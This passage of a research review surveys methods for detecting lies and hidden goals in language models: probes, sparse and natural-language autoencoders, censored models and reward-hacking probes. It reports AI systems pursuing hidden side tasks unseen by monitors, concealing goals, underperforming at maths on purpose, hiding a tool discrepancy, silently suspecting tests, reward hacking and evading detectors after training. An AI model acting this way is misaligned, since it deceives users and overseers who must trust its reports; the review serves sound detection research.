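The judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the researchers checked beliefs. They had trained the organisms to reason openly about their secrets and removed transcripts where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The judge then read that same kind of reasoning. Lies that left no trace in the reasoning had little chance of entering the test, so the score doesn't measure how well the judge would detect them. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies.

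Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still contribute to an audit alongside other methods. They did not train any of the models they tested against a detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that such training can make a model either honest or able to evade the detector.

### A larger training set

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all the falsehoods in it contradict something earlier in the same transcript or a well-known fact. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then say "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The researchers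 can label such cases without investigating each model's beliefs, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They first tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions for a hidden second task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 0.980 on the BashArena scenarios. The strongest black-box monitors, language models that read the agent's actions, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. For steps after the agent had begun its hidden task, one type of probe on Qwen3.5-397B had a detection rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model.

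The probes also cost far less to run, but the comparison favours them in some ways. The monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes beat a judge like UK AISI's. The monitors also could not see the agent's system prompt, whereas an agent's activations can reflect everything it has read, including an order to pursue a hidden task. A model that came up with its own scheme would have no such order. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guarded against the probes detecting the order itself by counting steps before the agent started on the hidden task as honest. But they set the 1% cutoff using honest steps from the test itself, which can't be done in advance for a new situation.

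Their test on hidden goals is closer to the UK AISI study. They used one organism for each of UK AISI's seven hidden behaviours, all on the newer Qwen model, and added one of their own. The most flexible FIBS probe, called the axial probe, compares with the "Did you lie?" probe as follows:

| | "Did you lie?" probe | FIBS axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 varied transcripts |
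| Activations read | One layer, at the yes-or-no answer | Six layers, across the final question and answer |
| Organisms tested | 13, on two Qwen models | 8, on one Qwen model |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.908 |

The improvement looks smaller in AUROC than it would if compared with the 0.65 in the earlier table, which is balanced accuracy at a fixed cutoff. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of test cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it didn't. They hid the reasoning from the probes, but this selection had already removed ambiguous cases.

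A simpler method did just as well. The researchers asked the organisms whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913. This method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. The FIBS probes therefore show that lies in these organisms can be detected, but not that detecting them requires access to the model's internals.

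The results also varied a lot between organisms. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and only 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But UK AISI had counted this belief among those it had verified best. Both could be right if the model represents the goal while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. If so, verifying a belief in one setting doesn't establish that a denial in another is a lie.

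A similar limit appears with the model organism that FAR.AI added, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate for both groups, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an auditor who questioned it as a free user would probably learn nothing about the steering.

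Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that FIBS is largely artificial. In November FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic agent scenarios across several domains, and used it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of increasing size. The scenarios are still synthetic, so they don't supply the examples of spontaneous strategic deception that Smith and colleagues want.

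Black-box methods have done better elsewhere. In a retrospective on a lie-detection competition, EleutherAI reports that a small judge model worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. One reason is that the judge could use its own knowledge as a proxy for the larger model's. This works for trivia but can't work for a backdoor that only the larger model understands.

### One signature or several

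Probes might generalize poorly because models represent different kinds of lie in different ways. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the honest and dishonest prompts, the facts, the layer and the words the probe reads. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The general prompts used in 2025 gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement gave 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure overstates performance because they chose each probe after seeing its score. In a fairer test, on new scenarios written for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one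 for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the top three for only 8.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and two other kinds of deception gave very similar scores, while the counterfeiting probe's scores differed. A few overlapping signatures would fit this pattern best, at least in one small model, so the evidence doesn't favour 16 separate signatures either.

Within a single dataset, lies are easy to separate from honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 24B, using one dataset in which the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous. On that dataset, a standard probe trained on other lies had an AUROC of about 0.14, so it usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of the dataset scored about 0.94 on the other half. The second result is weak evidence for a lie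 signature, because any quirk that distinguishes lies from honest answers in that one dataset would produce it.

The evidence is mixed on whether more varied training data solves the problem. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole models, instead of probes, to say whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and combining datasets didn't help. By contrast, the FIBS probes were still improving on SHADE-Arena when the training set reached 153,000 transcripts. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since Hopkins and colleagues used only about 5,000 examples for each division of their data. The follow-up questions in FIBS may also make the task easier by turning many kinds of deception into one, a false answer about what the model has just done.

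That would help anyone building a monitor, because the monitor could work without a single signature shared by all lies. It would not answer UK AISI's question about a mechanism that every lie must use. On SHADE-Arena, simple linear probes on the larger models mostly scored within 0.05 AUROC of the complex ones, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 against 0.98. On that model at least, the simple probes missed much of the useful information.

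## Readings from released models: sparse autoencoders and what followed

A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to find. If an auditor doesn't suspect that a model is steering customers towards a particular cloud company, they have no examples to train a probe on. Mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up approach, would instead break activations into parts that people can read, so an auditor might find a hidden goal without having guessed it first.

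### From neurons to latents

The obvious parts to try are single neurons, here meaning the individual numbers in an activation, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time.

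Suppose a model has two neurons but represents three concepts: "France" along (1, 0), "cooking" along (0, 1) and "false" along (0.6, 0.8). A false statement about neither France nor cooking might produce the activations (3, 4), while a true statement about France could produce (3, 0). The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which concept is present.

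A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the three concepts from the two numbers. It has a dictionary of latents, each with its own direction, and processes an activation in three steps:

1. The encoder scores every latent. Here it multiplies and adds as a probe does, which gives 3 for "France", 4 for "cooking" and (0.6 × 3) + (0.8 × 4) = 5 for "false".
2. It keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps one, only "false" remains active, at 5.
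3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions until the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. No one specifies the concepts in advance. People or other language models name the latents afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

Another version lets the number of active latents vary but penalises using many of them:

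loss = squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations + λ × total strength of the latents

The total strength stands in for the number of active latents, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0.1, three ways of rebuilding (3, 4) compare as follows:

| Active latents | Rebuilt activation | Squared distance | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
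| "France" at 3, "cooking" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Cooking" at 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |

The penalty makes the autoencoder represent (3, 4) as "false" alone rather than as "France" and "cooking" together. This can be wrong, because a true statement about French cooking could also produce (3, 4), and the autoencoder would label it "false". Real activations have thousands of numbers, so such an exact collision is unlikely, but the method still depends on the sparsest description being the right one.

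In June 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment researchers reported an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes how they kept most of the latents in use. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents in their tests stopped responding to anything during training, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent autoencoder.

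OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one latent that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Many other latents had no clear pattern. The autoencoder also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI thought fully mapping such a model might take billions or trillions of latents.

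### Latents against plain probes

A lie detector built on latents would have to work better than a plain probe, or at least find something a probe misses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on those. They expected this to help when training examples were few, mislabelled or unevenly split between "yes" and "no", or when the test data differed from the training data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the data.

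It didn't help on average in any of these conditions. Latent-based probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, reading latents across the whole text instead of only at its last token raised that share to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could read the whole text too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

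A latent's name can be misleading. One latent that seemed to stand for "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was only 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A latent named "deception" could have a similar gap that isn't apparent from its name.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results when detecting users who want help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and tested them on requests disguised with other jailbreaks. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the plain probe on the new jailbreaks. The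 team also trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder. Their AUROC on the new jailbreaks was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

The team then made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these results and similar ones from other groups. It also noted that Apollo Research had tried latent-based probes on deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes, a simpler method, did better. That comparison is closest to what the grant call asked for.

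Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that these tests all start from a concept someone has already specified. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team made one such discovery when a latent that responded to question marks led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected the data before training the plain probe, so the autoencoder contributed to that probe's near-perfect score. They acknowledge that simpler methods might have found the same flaw, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with flaws in their own datasets.

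This defence does not extend to the narrower task of lie detection, because researchers can specify the concept "false" in advance. It does not settle whether latents can show an auditor what a model is lying about.

### What reverse-engineering still lacks

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review of open problems for Schmidt Sciences. They divide reverse-engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. Most of the faults they list in sparse autoencoders concern the splitting:

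- **Missing information.** The errors in rebuilt activations aren't random, so autoencoders may systematically miss some of what a model represents.
- **Sparsity.** Fewer active latents don't always make a description easier to understand. In "feature absorption", a general latent stays silent where a more specific one covers the case. A latent for falsehood might then miss, say, false statements about medicine.
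- **Dependence on data.** Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. A method that finds a model's basic units shouldn't depend so much on what text people feed it.
- **Activations instead of mechanisms.** Latents describe what is present at one point in the computation, but not how the model produced it or what it does with it.

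Researchers also have no agreed definition of the "features" that latents are supposed to match, so it is hard to tell when an autoencoder has succeeded. One way around this is to test autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, did this and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents match the true features.

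### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and also teaches the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately.

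An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because activations have never appeared in its prompts before. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking" about at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these summaries, after which the rebuilt activations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

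Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. This is strong confirmation, because the training data does not depend on what the verbalizer writes.

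Another case from the audit is closer to lying. A user told the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The answer is correct, so a probe for falsehood might well not flag it, but the user would wrongly assume that it came from the tool.

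The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent contributed to an output. The graphs confirmed that the model gave more weight to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. This result supports the explanation of the arithmetic but doesn't settle what the model intended.

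The descriptions also pointed to suspicions that the model kept to itself. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. It declined without mentioning a test, while a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Since nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers looked at whether such readings changed when they should:

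- They were more common in tests than in ordinary use. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, or two of 50, and both sessions were about designing tests.
- They became more or less common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test".
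- They became less common, or stayed level, on all 11 tests that the researchers rewrote to look more realistic.

These checks make it likely that the descriptions reflect something real about test awareness. But neither the checks nor the audit cases give a miss rate. The audit cases show only that a reading helped investigators on a particular occasion, and nobody can count the deceptions that the readings missed.

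In the blackmail test, the model openly voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions indicated it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, which explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

### Why the descriptions can be wrong

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. In principle, the two copies could develop a code in which text means one thing to people and another to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse.

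A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Further training didn't make these errors less frequent. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. But they could test these rules only on claims that can be checked against the text. A claim that the model intends to deceive can't be checked this way, and a capable verbalizer might infer an intention that isn't in the activation.

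Anthropic also tested the method on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. The test bears on the argument that autoencoders are good at finding the unexpected. Another Claude model had to audit the organism and find the root cause of its odd behaviour. Auditors with natural language autoencoders could do this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without that data. Their latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them.

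The comparison is not entirely even. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that taught the organism about the flaws, but the autoencoder in this comparison was trained only on general text. The verbalizer wasn't trained on those documents either, but it began as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained the secret. It may have drawn the secret partly from those weights rather than from the activations.

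The method takes too much compute to use outside audits for now. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes need far less compute, so they are much better suited to constant monitoring.

### Models that withhold what they know

To count the lies a detector misses, researchers need answers they can label independently, preferably from a model that nobody trained to lie for an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found candidates in Chinese models that censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. These models often refuse questions about such topics or answer falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly.

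The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions, chosen because Qwen3-32B tended to answer them inaccurately. To establish the facts, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times and had another model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts.

They also had good evidence that the models had learned many of these facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers normally included 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, they included 73%. The additional facts can't have come from this training data, so the model must have learned them earlier.

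Casademunt and colleagues compared three lie detection methods. The first used trained linear probes much like the 2025 Apollo probe. The second asked the censored model whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. The third showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked it to judge the accuracy.

This last method, which needs no access to activations, did almost as well as having the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers. The probes came close to it on the smaller model but did worse on Qwen3-32B. Asking for a confession worked on Qwen3-32B, with more false alarms, but failed on the smaller model, which confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The researchers also tried using a sparse autoencoder to find suppressed facts, but left it out of the main comparison because most of its latents only reflected the words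 in the text the model was processing.

The probes' success on censored topics is encouraging, since their training data contained nothing political. But the result somewhat overstates how well they work, because the researchers chose the probes' layer and training prompts partly by their performance on ten similar questions, and left out answers that were hard to label as truthful or untruthful. The researchers also labeled answers by accuracy, but the model may not have known the truth in every case.

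Even so, the study gives little reason to prefer probes except that they are cheaper. A censored model will apparently judge an answer fairly when it doesn't recognise the answer as its own. That weakness may be specific to censorship, which trains a model to avoid certain statements but not to keep hiding them when questioned. A model that strategically deceives its users would also have a reason to lie as a judge, so a probe might have an advantage that this test couldn't show.

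### Probes for reward hacking

Some of the newest readings concern cheating rather than lying. An AI agent reward hacks when it exploits a task's scoring without doing what people wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in its probes succeeding.

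The company's researchers derived a direction for reward hacking from simple, artificial coding examples, again by subtracting one average activation from another. To see what the direction represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than just a quirk of the code.

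Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. That would be an advantage over the text-based judges that did well in other studies. But a case flagged by the probe alone counts as a success only if independent evidence confirms the cheating.

Reward hacking also overlaps only partly with lying. An agent told to work out a problem cheats if it copies a remembered solution, but it lies only if it then claims the work as its own. The cheating is far more common than lies are likely to be in everyday use. When 96% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags every attempt is right 96% of the time, so success there is weak evidence that a monitor could find one lie in 10,000 answers.
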